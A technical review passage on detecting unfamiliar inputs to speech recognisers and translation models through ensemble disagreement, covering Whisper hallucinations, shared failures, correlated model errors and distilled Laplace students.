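| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 31.0% |
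| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 9.3% |

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for large-v3 and 72.6% for the much smaller Whisper small on its own non-speech test set. The gap between these figures and the 40.3% probably comes from differences in the clips and settings. For example, Zolkepli let the model choose the language, while Barański and colleagues fixed it to English and left out music because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs.

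Zolkepli's figures suggest that, for one pair of models, disagreement would catch most of the invented text. On the "other sounds", large-v3 returned words for 89.9% of clips and the Malay-tuned model for 9.3%. Even if large-v3 also returned words for all of that 9.3%, it was the only one of the two to do so for 80.6% of clips, and comparing the two transcripts would flag all of those.

However, the Malay-tuned model also leaves out real speech. It recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. An ensemble with this model would therefore raise many false alarms. To fix this, Zolkepli trained Whisper on non-speech audio and spoken versions of the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model returned words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It would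 work better in an ensemble with an ordinary Whisper model, though Zolkepli did not test the two as a detector.

Large-v2 and large-v3 both return words for most non-speech clips, so a detector has to rely on differences between their words. If each model produced text independently, with the frequencies that Barański and colleagues found in 2025, two models would produce the same text only about 8% of the time. Real models' outputs may match more often, especially if the models share training audio.

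Voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, also guards against this kind of input and requires less computation than an ensemble. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after clips of real speech, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8%. Removing the non-speech parts with the Silero detector lowered it to 8.0%, while an older detector, WebRTC, lowered it only to 68.3%.

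### Accents, noise and impaired speech

A recogniser that does well on a language overall can still do badly on some of its speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares recognisers on six English accents and reports that Whisper large-v3 had the best overall word error rate but reached 19.0% on Indian-accented speech, worse than Whisper small at 17.6%. Across 511 Indian-accented clips, Whisper large-v3 added 495 words that nobody had said, mostly repetitions. These additions amounted to 9.62% of the words spoken, ten times its rate for US accents.

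A recogniser built on the language model Qwen3-1.7B had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% on all six accents. Comparing its transcripts with Whisper's should therefore expose many of the repetitions. The comparison would also flag Indian-accented speech for manual checking more often, including some that the Qwen3 recogniser had transcribed correctly.

Different recognisers also make different errors in noise. Of the recognisers compared in *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Whisper models left out the fewest words but added the most when the noise was heavy. If one system adds words where another leaves them out, their transcripts diverge, which helps a detector based on disagreement.

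For impaired speech, Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. Aphasia is a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were absent from the audio, and in 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused longer. A detector judged by its average performance could easily miss failures this rare, since the other 99% of transcripts would dominate its test results.

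### What disagreement finds in current recognisers

Recent studies mostly use disagreement to find wrong words or select reliable transcripts, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well it detects OOD audio.

Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, tested disagreement between transcripts on seven Russian lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes. They compared Whisper large-v3's transcript with one from Wav2Vec2, a recogniser with a different design, and with Whisper's transcript of the same audio stretched by 33%. In each comparison, they marked words as uncertain where the two transcripts differed. Neither comparison reliably found more errors than Whisper's token probabilities. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught about 35% of the wrong ones, not counting words that Whisper missed entirely.

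The recordings were ordinary lectures in a language both systems had been trained on, so the result is about detecting errors on familiar input. It agrees with Malinin and Gales's finding that total uncertainty is better at detecting such errors. Bondarenko and colleagues caution that seven recordings are too few to separate the methods clearly, and they left a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout for future work.

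*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used disagreement to search for invented text in real speech. The researchers ran four versions of Whisper and three recognisers from Nvidia on 57,390 clips of company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. They ranked the clips by the average word error rate between pairs of transcripts, took clips from the top of the ranking, and had people mark every invented word. The final dataset has 3,611 clips.

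On average, a recogniser invented text in 30.9% of these high-disagreement clips, with rates ranging from 21.4% to 43.8%. Ranking clips by disagreement therefore found many inventions, although most individual transcripts had none. The annotators did not label clips with low disagreement, so the number of inventions the ranking missed is unknown. It probably missed some, because thirteen phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared in the lists of invented text for all seven recognisers, and recognisers that invent the same phrase for a clip do not disagree.

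In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the same clips to test three values that Whisper computes to check its own output: the average log-probability, a measure of repetition, and the estimated probability that the clip has no speech. A classifier trained on all three found invented text with an F1 score of only 23.6%. F1 combines the share of flagged transcripts that are wrong with the share of wrong transcripts that the classifier flags, and 100% is perfect. They conclude that the values can't distinguish invented text from the general effects of bad audio. An OOD audio detector would not need to make that distinction, so this result is weaker evidence against using confidence for OOD detection than it first appears.

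Agreement can also identify transcripts that are likely to be correct. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) compares the original Whisper with a version fine-tuned for the task. When Dutch children read a known text aloud, the original made an error in 56.2% of utterances. Keeping only utterances where the fine-tuned model's transcript matched the text retained 42.1% of them, and 2.8% of those retained contained errors. Requiring both models to match the text lowered the error rate to 1.7% but retained only 26.6% of utterances. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing transcripts with the known text rather than from adding the second model.

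Dialogue had no known text, so utterances were kept only if the two models returned identical transcripts and a language model judged them reliable. This retained 40.5% of the Dutch utterances, with errors in 2.6%, and 21.0% of the English ones, with errors in 2.0%.

Some systems use several recognisers to correct the transcript instead of flagging it. *Sommelier* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three recognisers, including Whisper, vote on each word. The pipeline accepts a word if two of them agree on it, which removes Whisper's hallucinations when the other two agree on something else. If all three differ, it keeps Whisper's word, even though a detector would have the strongest reason to flag the input in that case.

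### Checking one clip with several recognisers

The following steps adapt the procedure from *HALAS* and need only the finished transcripts.

1. Transcribe the clip with every recogniser, using the same language setting.
2. Check each transcript for repeated phrases, record any loop as a separate warning, and reduce it to one copy.
3. Convert all transcripts to the same spelling, number format and punctuation.
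4. Compute the word error rate for every pair, using each transcript in turn as the reference.
5. Average the results and flag the clip if the average is above the threshold.

The language setting matters because automatic language detection can fail on unfamiliar accents. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper small identified US English as English in 98.5% of clips but Malaysian English in only 61.4%. If one recogniser writes in another language, its transcript will differ almost completely from the others, even though the others may be right. Loops need a separate check because a phrase repeated a hundred times would otherwise dominate the average.

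Step 3 prevents false disagreement. Suppose a speaker says that an organisation paid twenty-five dollars on the third of May, and three recognisers return these transcripts:

- A: "The organisation paid twenty-five dollars on May third."
- B: "The organization paid $25 on May 3rd."
- C: "The organisation paid twenty-nine dollars on May third."

A and B are both right, but C has the wrong amount. The table gives the word error rate for each pair, averaged over both directions. "Basic clean-up" removes capitals, punctuation and symbols. "Full clean-up" also turns every transcript into the form "the organization paid 25 dollars on may 3rd".

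| Pair | Basic clean-up | Full clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both right) | 63% | 0% |
| A and C | 11% | 12.5% |
| B and C | 63% | 12.5% |
| Average | 46% | 8% |

After the basic clean-up, the two correct transcripts, A and B, differ far more than A differs from the wrong one. Turning A (nine words) into B (seven words) takes five changes: one for the spelling of "organisation", three to turn "twenty five dollars" into "25", and one for the date. The full clean-up removes these differences and leaves only the error in the wrong transcript.

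Other languages need their own rules. Bondarenko and colleagues found that one system may write a foreign name in Latin letters and another in Cyrillic. They ignore such differences because both spellings are probably valid. They also join words that one transcript has split, such as "no thing" for "nothing". For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Thai, a builder can count characters instead of words.

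Empty transcripts also need a rule, because the word error rate divides by the number of words in the reference and is undefined when there are none. This happens when one recogniser correctly returns nothing for a silent clip and another returns "thank you". A simple solution is to count the pair as 100% different if one transcript is empty and as identical if both are.

Very short clips can also score too high. If one recogniser writes "yes" and another "yeah", the word error rate is 100%, although the difference hardly matters. The *HALAS* selection seems to show this effect. In the full collection, 95% of clips were shorter than 17.6 seconds, but in the larger part of the selected set, 95% were shorter than 8.0 seconds. Barański and colleagues therefore restricted their test set to clips longer than one second with at least three words. A builder could instead compare short clips only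 with other short clips when setting the threshold.

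## Inputs that all members get wrong in the same way

A shared failure is an OOD input to which all members of an ensemble respond in the same wrong way. For example, two speech recognisers may both write "thank you" for a silent recording, or ten translation models may all copy the same French sentence into their output. A detector based on disagreement accepts both inputs because the members agree completely.

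The case for using disagreement rests on three premises:

1. Members agree on familiar inputs.
2. The training data leave open how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs.
3. Training fills that gap differently in each member.

Good evidence supports the premise that members agree on familiar inputs. Malinin and Gales scored human translations and transcripts by averaging the members' predictions at the token level and at the sequence level. The two methods give nearly the same result when the members agree. For English to German, the negative log-probability per token was 1.33 with token-level averaging and 1.36 with sequence-level averaging. For clean speech, it was 0.20 and 0.23. The gap was wider for noisier speech, at 0.48 and 0.58.

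The other two premises are weaker. Sometimes the members learn a wrong response to an unfamiliar input from the training data. In other cases the data contain nothing relevant to the input, but the members produce the same wrong output because they share a design.

### Identical predictions always score zero

Suppose every member gives the same distribution $p$ over the next token. The ensemble average is then also $p$, and the three quantities behind the main scores are all equal to its entropy:

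$$D = H = C = -\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k)$$

Mutual information, RMI and EPKL measure differences between the members' predicted probabilities, so all three are zero when those probabilities match, as are the scores for whole outputs. BLEU variance and cross-WER are zero when the members' output texts match.

When all members agree, a perfect translation and a copied French sentence can both score zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so a fully shared failure ranks below every ordinary input on which the members differ at all. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one OOD and one in-distribution input, in which the OOD input scores higher. If 30% of the OOD inputs trigger a shared response and score below all in-distribution inputs, AUROC cannot exceed 70%, even if the other OOD inputs score higher in all their pairs. If those inputs score higher in 95% of their pairs, AUROC is 66.5%.

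The FPR95 in this illustration is at least 30%, because any threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs also accepts the shared failures, which score lower. Adding members changes neither this limit nor the one on AUROC unless a new member disagrees with the others on these inputs. If the shared failures were instead scattered evenly among the in-distribution scores, they would score higher than an in-distribution input half the time, and the highest possible AUROC would be 85%.

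AUROC alone does not show how many inputs all members get wrong in the same way. The AUROC of 68% for German input to the English-to-French models could mean that the detector misses a third of the sentences completely, or that it separates all of them only weakly from in-distribution input. A histogram of the scores would help distinguish these cases.

### Why members need not differ away from the data

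In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue that even exact Bayesian inference need not produce disagreement on OOD inputs. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weight settings that are plausible given the data, instead of a single setting. Separately trained ensemble members are a rough substitute for samples from that distribution. If the argument is right, a better approximation might not remove the failures that members share.

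In one thought experiment, there are only two candidate functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$. Observing the data rules out $h$, so no uncertainty remains about the function's output, even at inputs unlike any in the data.

Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so Henning and colleagues also studied infinitely wide networks. These behave like Gaussian processes, for which exact calculation is possible in regression. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x, x')$, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. Its uncertainty at a new input $x_*$ is

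$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training. The sum is the uncertainty that the training inputs $x_i$ remove, with weights $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and the new input.

With the radial basis function, a popular kernel, uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, as a detector needs. The kernel is $k = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ is a fixed length. With a single noise-free training point, the uncertainty is $1-k^2$. That is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.9999 at distance $3\ell$, which is almost its value of 1 before training.

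The kernels of common neural networks do not behave this way. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero, Henning and colleagues found that the uncertainty before training already varies from input to input. They also found no link between the kernel and the distance between inputs. They got similar results for networks of finite width when sampling the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method.

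A shared design can force ensemble members to agree. For example, if a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added inside each layer), multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten, whatever its weights are. Two such networks that give the same output for a training input therefore also agree on an input ten times as large, even if neither has trained on anything like it. Translation models have biases and other components that break this rule, but their shared design may still lead them to similar outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

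D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, add that generalising well may trade off against detecting OOD inputs. A model generalises by extending patterns from its training data to new inputs. If all members extend the same pattern, they agree on those inputs, so disagreement cannot distinguish inputs where the pattern still holds from those where it doesn't.

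Henning and colleagues' 2021 experiments used regression problems with few input dimensions. They show that ensemble members aren't guaranteed to disagree on OOD inputs, but they don't show how often members agree on such inputs in translation or speech recognition.

### Less disagreement in larger models

The size of the members may also affect how much they differ. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained 24 image classifiers and divided them into equal groups, varying the group size from 1 to 12. He averaged the predictions within each group and measured how much the groups disagreed.

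Disagreement between groups shrank as the groups grew, because averages of many models vary less than single models do. If the members are independent, averages of twelve have one-twelfth the variance of single members. The AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar images of house numbers from familiar images also fell slowly.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves internally like an ensemble because it averages the signals of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble his ensembles of ensembles. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images as he made the networks wider. He recovered much of the lost disagreement by dividing one wide network into ten sub-networks that used different parts of its weights.

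Less disagreement didn't always mean worse detection. With the digit classifiers, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly as the networks grew. Kirsch says that his results don't prove the hypothesis, and all his OOD tests used image classifiers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found less disagreement in larger language models.

### Copied sentences in the training data

Copying the source sentence is the clearest example of a wrong response that every member may learn from the training data. Translation models learn from parallel corpora, which pair sentences with their translations. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard corpora, English-German and English-French, the supposed translation mostly repeated the English source. Even at 1.1%, the smaller corpus of 4.5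 million pairs would contain about 50,000 such copies.

A sentence pair counted as a copy if at least half of its distinct words, ignoring punctuation and numbers, appeared on both sides. The test sets contained no copies because people had checked them.

When the English-to-French model translated ordinary English, it copied the source text more often than the training data did. The rate was 2.6% when beam search kept one hypothesis, 2.9% with five and 3.5% with twenty. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, close to the share of copies in the training data, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue the copy. A wider beam is more likely to keep that improbable first word, and the rest of the copy then scores higher than a real translation.

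To test whether copied pairs cause the problem, Ott and colleagues took a small English-German corpus without copies, replaced a known share of the translations with the source text, and trained models on the result. When 1% of the pairs were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam width of 20. When 10% were copies, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width above 1.

These experiments show that copied pairs make a translation model copy ordinary English. Ott and colleagues did not test ensembles or give the models sentences in the wrong language, so the experiments don't show that the same pairs make every member of an ensemble copy French.

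Ensemble members plausibly share the error of copying the input instead of translating it. In outputs sampled from translation models, the share of full and partial copies matched the share of copies in the training data. If the data determine the rate of copying, a different random seed should change it little. The ensembles that Malinin and Gales trained also copied with high confidence, which is only possible if most members give the copied tokens a high probability.

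The models were unlikely to start copying an English sentence, so something about a French or German sentence must make them much more likely to do so. Perhaps they have learned to copy unfamiliar words because translators often leave names and titles unchanged. *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (2022) offers some support for this. It tested English-to-Chinese models on sentences with small parts deleted. With ten times as much training data, the rate of severe errors stayed at about 0.1%, but errors classed as an inability to translate tripled. The study attributes these errors to names left untranslated in the training data, and the larger corpus contained more such names.

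A direct test would be to train one ensemble on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without copied pairs, then compare how much the members of each ensemble disagree on French sentences. This would also show whether the useful disagreement occurs mainly at the start of the output. If every member is almost certain to continue a copy after three tokens, the later tokens add little to the score.

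### Tokenisers, designs and pretrained models

All members usually share a tokeniser, which splits the input text into tokens. Ott and colleagues used a joint vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens for English and German, so a model could output any token that appeared in its input, which makes copying easy. A tokeniser can also discard information, for example by replacing every character it doesn't know with the same "unknown" token. Two very different inputs may then become the same sequence of tokens, and no member can distinguish them, however much random variation there is in training.

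Models that share a design may have the same weak points even if they are trained separately. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines two speech recognisers that both process audio with a Conformer encoder but use different methods to turn the encoder's output into text. In both, skipping the encoder's final block changed the transcript of nearly every clip, while skipping a middle block had little effect. If noise disrupts that final block, both recognisers may no longer be guided by the audio, which Sayed and colleagues present as a precondition for invented text. They did not test whether the two recognisers invent the same words, which would keep disagreement low.

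Speech recognisers share a stock of hallucinated phrases. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues compared how often each of seven recognisers hallucinated each phrase. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical frequencies, Whisper large-v2, large-v3 and a faster version of large-v3 all scored above 0.84 against one another. CrisperWhisper, a fine-tuned version of large-v2, was not in this group. On average, a recogniser's ten most common hallucinations made up 55% of its hallucinated text.

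Nvidia's Parakeet differed from most of the other recognisers, including two others from Nvidia, so the maker's name is an unreliable guide to which recognisers fail alike. These figures compare how often each recogniser invents each phrase overall, so they don't show how often two recognisers invent the same phrase for the same clip. However, the more a few phrases dominate, the more often recognisers will match by chance.

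Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also share any of its mistakes that fine-tuning doesn't correct. The mBART ensembles that did worse than chance on French may be an example, though nobody has traced their failure to pretraining.

Even components that do different jobs can fail on the same inputs if their training data is similar. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, an early study, examined a system that recognised speech and then translated it in separate stages. In a test with short utterances, the final stage produced a good translation for 86.1% of those with no earlier error, but for only 61.5% of those with an earlier error that could be corrected. The study suggests that all the stages did badly on similar utterances because they had learned from similar data.

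### How errors correlate across language models

Correlation measures how far the members' errors rise and fall together from one input to the next. Suppose the errors are numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of members has the same correlation $\rho$. The average of $M$ members then has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, each member's error consists of a shared part with 60% of the variance and an individual part with 40%. Averaging ten members reduces the individual part to 4% but leaves the shared part unchanged, so 64% of one member's error variance remains. Adding more members cannot bring it below 60%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes this limit as classical theory.

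Disagreement between ensemble members reflects only the part of each member's error that the others don't share. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, disagreement captures 40% of the error variance on average, and adding members only makes the estimate of that 40% more precise.

Recent papers have measured correlations of this size. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. In the main data set, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models come from three different companies.

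*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 language models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A detector that compared only the two models' chosen answers would miss these matching errors.

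Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and, where known, design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

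Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A builder who combined these two for variety would have seen almost no disagreement on the questions that both got wrong.

The average correlation between pairs of members can hide how often all members fail together. For example, suppose three models answer four questions. All three fail the first question, and a different single model fails each of the others. Each model fails half the questions, and each pair fails one question in four together, the rate expected from independent models, so the correlation between any two is zero. Yet all three fail together on 25% of the questions, twice the 12.5% expected from independent models.

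Chen measured this effect with 67 language models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the statistical model clearly underestimated the joint failures.

Disagreement can reveal an input that every model gets wrong if their wrong answers differ. For example, models can give 67 different wrong answers to a mathematics problem. Translations can also be wrong in many ways, but disagreement can miss errors such as copying the input or producing a stock phrase like "thank you", because many models make the same one.

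Ensemble members can also disagree when their majority vote is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all fifteen were wrong on only 1.6%. Since the vote was wrong on 15.7%, at least one model disagreed with it and was right in about nine in ten of those cases. A detector could use that disagreement, although at least one of fifteen models will also often disagree when the vote is right.

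These studies test language models, which are sequence-to-sequence models in the broad sense, on ordinary questions that call for multiple-choice answers, numbers or short solutions. None measures shared failures on OOD text or audio. The studies are good evidence that separately developed models make similar errors, but weaker evidence of how often translation or speech recognition models will do so on unfamiliar inputs.

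### Choosing members that fail differently

Evidence from other tasks suggests that building the ensemble from models with different data, designs or pretraining would reduce these shared errors, but not eliminate them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Mixing models gave the most independent failures, but voting still achieved less than half the improvement that full independence would have brought.

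Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one model's verdicts with those of a second checking system helped most, by 10.0 percentage points, when their errors were least similar, and by only 3.0 points when their errors were most similar. The study compared only six arrangements, but its results support choosing ensemble members by their measured errors rather than by their developers.

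For translation, a builder can run the candidate models on sentences in the wrong language and count how often each one copies the input instead of translating it. Suppose one model copies 60% of the French sentences and another copies 50%. If their failures were independent, about 30% of the sentences would be copied by both. If the overlap is 45%, the two models share most of their failures, and a third model with a different training history would be more useful than another model trained the same way from a new seed.

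Random differences between the members' training data may not help. A bootstrap sample, for example, contains copied pairs at the same rate, on average, as the full corpus. The builder has to remove the copied pairs from the training data of at least some members.

Even one member that doesn't copy could raise RMI considerably. In the earlier made-up example, nine members gave a French token a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gave it 0.5, which contributed 0.018 to the score. If the tenth had learned from clean data and gave the token 0.01, the contribution would be 0.355, about twenty times as much. Nobody seems to have tested such an ensemble. The member that doesn't copy might also disagree with the others on ordinary sentences, especially on names that a translator should leave unchanged.

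Diversity among ensemble members offers limited protection against deliberate attacks, because an input crafted to fool one member can also fool the others, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

### Removing copies and checking for them

Ott and colleagues tried two ways to reduce copying. They scored each sentence pair in the training data with a model trained on a cleaner corpus and removed the pairs that scored badly, which left about 4 million of 5.9 million pairs. They also made the beam search discard any finished translation that overlapped with its source by 50% or more. Both methods greatly reduced the harm from wide beams, and together they improved the best BLEU score by 0.5 points.

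Those results are for ordinary English, but they suggest that cleaning the data would also reduce copying of foreign text. They don't show what the models would write instead. Disagreement would easily detect the foreign inputs if each member produced different nonsense, as the dropout samples did for Dutch, but not if all the members produced the same fluent German sentence.

Discarding copies during the search also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because the system returns another hypothesis and the copy, which would have been a sign of an unfamiliar input, is lost. It would be safer to let the search finish and then flag the input if the output is a copy.

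The test can use the overlap rule that Ott and colleagues applied to the training data. The rule gives a copied French sentence an overlap of 100%, however confident the members are. But it also flags some correct translations, such as the German "Maria Schmidt besucht Berlin" for "Maria Schmidt visits Berlin". These sentences share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 60%. A builder could require a minimum length, raise the limit or leave names out of the count.

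A language identifier, a small classifier that recognises which language a text is in, can filter out a French sentence before it reaches the translation models. It doesn't depend on those models, so the errors they share on French don't affect it. There seems to be no published test of a language identifier used alongside an ensemble of translation models. It is likely to make mistakes on very short texts and on sentences that mix languages.

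The checks should cover different cases. The table gives the result to expect from each one for an English-to-German system.

| Input and response | Disagreement | Copy check | Language identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, which all members copy | misses it | flags it | flags it |
| French, which members turn into different nonsense | flags it | misses it | flags it |
| Shuffled English, with varied translations | flags it | misses it | probably misses it |
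| Unusual English, which all members mistranslate alike | misses it | misses it | misses it |

For speech, voice activity detection takes the place of the language identifier, and a list of commonly invented phrases can replace the copy check. In the high-disagreement clips that Barański and colleagues annotated, each recogniser's thirty most common phrases made up 75% of its inventions on average. People also say many of these phrases, so the system should check the recording for speech before rejecting a transcript that matches the list.

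The last row of the table is the hardest case. When a technical term has an everyday meaning that dominates the training corpus, every member may produce the everyday translation with high confidence. The input is in English, the output is fluent German, and no words reveal the mistake. Only a member that has learned the technical meaning, or a detector that analyzes the input itself, might detect it.

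## Detectors that run only one model

An ensemble has to run every member on every input, and it misses mistakes that all its members share. Two other kinds of detector run only one model. A distilled student is a single model trained to imitate the ensemble, including its disagreement. A distance score compares the input with the training data, so it can flag an unfamiliar input even when every ensemble member would give the same wrong output.

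### Teaching one student the members' disagreement

Knowledge distillation trains a model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger system, the teacher. When the teacher is an ensemble, the student normally learns the members' average prediction. The student keeps much of the ensemble's accuracy and can be used to estimate total uncertainty, but not how much the members disagree, because averaging removes that information.

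Ensemble distribution distillation trains a single student model to preserve the disagreement between ensemble members. The student outputs a distribution over predictions that is narrow where the members agreed and wide where they differed. To score an input, the program draws several predictions from this distribution and estimates knowledge uncertainty with the usual mutual information formula, treating the draws as if they came from ensemble members.

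Early versions used a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every list of probabilities that adds up to 1. The student outputs one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each token $k$, and training lowers

$$\ln B(\alpha) - \sum_k \alpha_k \ln \tilde p(k)$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is a normalising factor and $\tilde p(k)$ is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for the token. The slope of this loss with respect to $\alpha_k$ contains the term $-\ln \tilde p(k)$. For a token with a probability of 0.9, that term is 0.1. For a token with a probability of one in a hundred million, it is 18.4. A translation model has tens of thousands of tokens, and at any position nearly all of them are wildly improbable, so training pulls hardest on the numbers that matter least.

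A large vocabulary makes this worse, but the method can also fail with only three classes. Fathullah and colleagues trained ten small networks to sort 3,000 points into three overlapping clusters, then tried to distil the networks into a Dirichlet student. Training diverged, and the student never learned to separate the classes.

### Modelling the logits

Fathullah and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. For each token, their student predicts a centre $\mu_k$ and a scale $\sigma_k$ for the members' logits. These two numbers define a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. At each position of a training sentence, with $M$ members and $K$ tokens, the student lowers

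$$\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{|z_{m,k}-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k}+\ln \sigma_k\right)$$

where $z_{m,k}$ is member $m$'s logit for token $k$. The first term penalises a centre that is far from the members' logits. The second stops the student from choosing a huge scale to make the first term small. Each logit pulls on the centre with a strength of $1/\sigma_k$, however far away it is, so one extreme value can't dominate.

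Adding the same constant to all of a member's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so two members could agree perfectly and still have very different logits. The logits therefore first need to be converted to log-probabilities by subtracting $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ from each one, which cancels any such constant.

Suppose five members give a token probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.10. The best-fitting Laplace distribution is centred on the median log-probability, which corresponds to 0.82, and its scale is the average distance from that centre, about 0.48. A Gaussian would be centred on the mean log-probability, which corresponds to 0.55 because the one low value reduces the mean. Fathullah and colleagues tried both distributions, and for this reason expected the Laplace version to train more reliably.

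Training also includes the ordinary distillation loss, to keep the average prediction accurate. When the student translates, it applies the softmax to the centres alone. It uses the scales only to estimate uncertainty, when the program samples logits from the distribution.

### The student beats its teacher

Most of the students learned from an ensemble of five snapshots. The next table compares them with that teacher and with five separately trained models on AUROC for detecting OOD text by mutual information. The "Dirichlet student" was trained with a modified loss that makes training on large vocabularies possible.

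| Detector | En-De medical | En-De Reddit | En-De Wikipedia | En-Ru medical | En-Ru Reddit | En-Ru Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate runs | 61.9% | 63.7% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 69.0% | 60.3% |
| Five snapshots (teacher) | 62.6% | 63.1% | 47.4% | 55.0% | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| Dirichlet student | 57.1% | 65.6% | 36.2% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| Laplace student | 73.1% | 66.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% | 70.2% |

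The Laplace student did better than its teacher on every test set. The biggest gain was 10.5 points, on medical text with the English-to-German models. On Reddit comments, the student gained less than four points for English to German and less than one for English to Russian. The paper's headline figure of up to about 10% comes from comparing the student with five separate runs, where the gains were about the same size as those over the teacher.

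The student and its teacher together took about twice as much training as a single English-to-German model. The student has 77.8 million parameters, compared with 304.5 million for the ensemble, and it scored 27.1 BLEU on news, half a point more than the teacher.

Even so, it is a modest detector. Its best AUROC is 73%, and the English-to-German student still did slightly worse than chance on the Wikipedia articles.

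### Why would a copy detect better than the original?

Surprisingly, the student outperformed the ensemble it was trained to imitate. To find out why, Fathullah and colleagues fitted a Laplace distribution directly to the logits of the five separately trained English-to-German models at each position, without using the student, and computed mutual information from samples of that distribution. If fitting the distribution explains the student's advantage, this modified ensemble should detect OOD text about as well as the student.

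Modifying the ensemble raised its AUROC from 61.9% to 72.1% on medical text and from 44.0% to 55.4% on Wikipedia articles, where it passed the student, but lowered it from 63.7% to 56.1% on Reddit comments. Fathullah and colleagues conclude that the modified ensemble closes the gap, but this is true of only two of the three test sets. Something else must explain why the student did well on Reddit.

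Their other explanation is that translation models become more confident as they generate a translation, so the ensemble's total uncertainty was lower for longer outputs. The medical and Wikipedia sentences are longer than the news sentences, so this effect makes them look familiar. The student's total uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with length.

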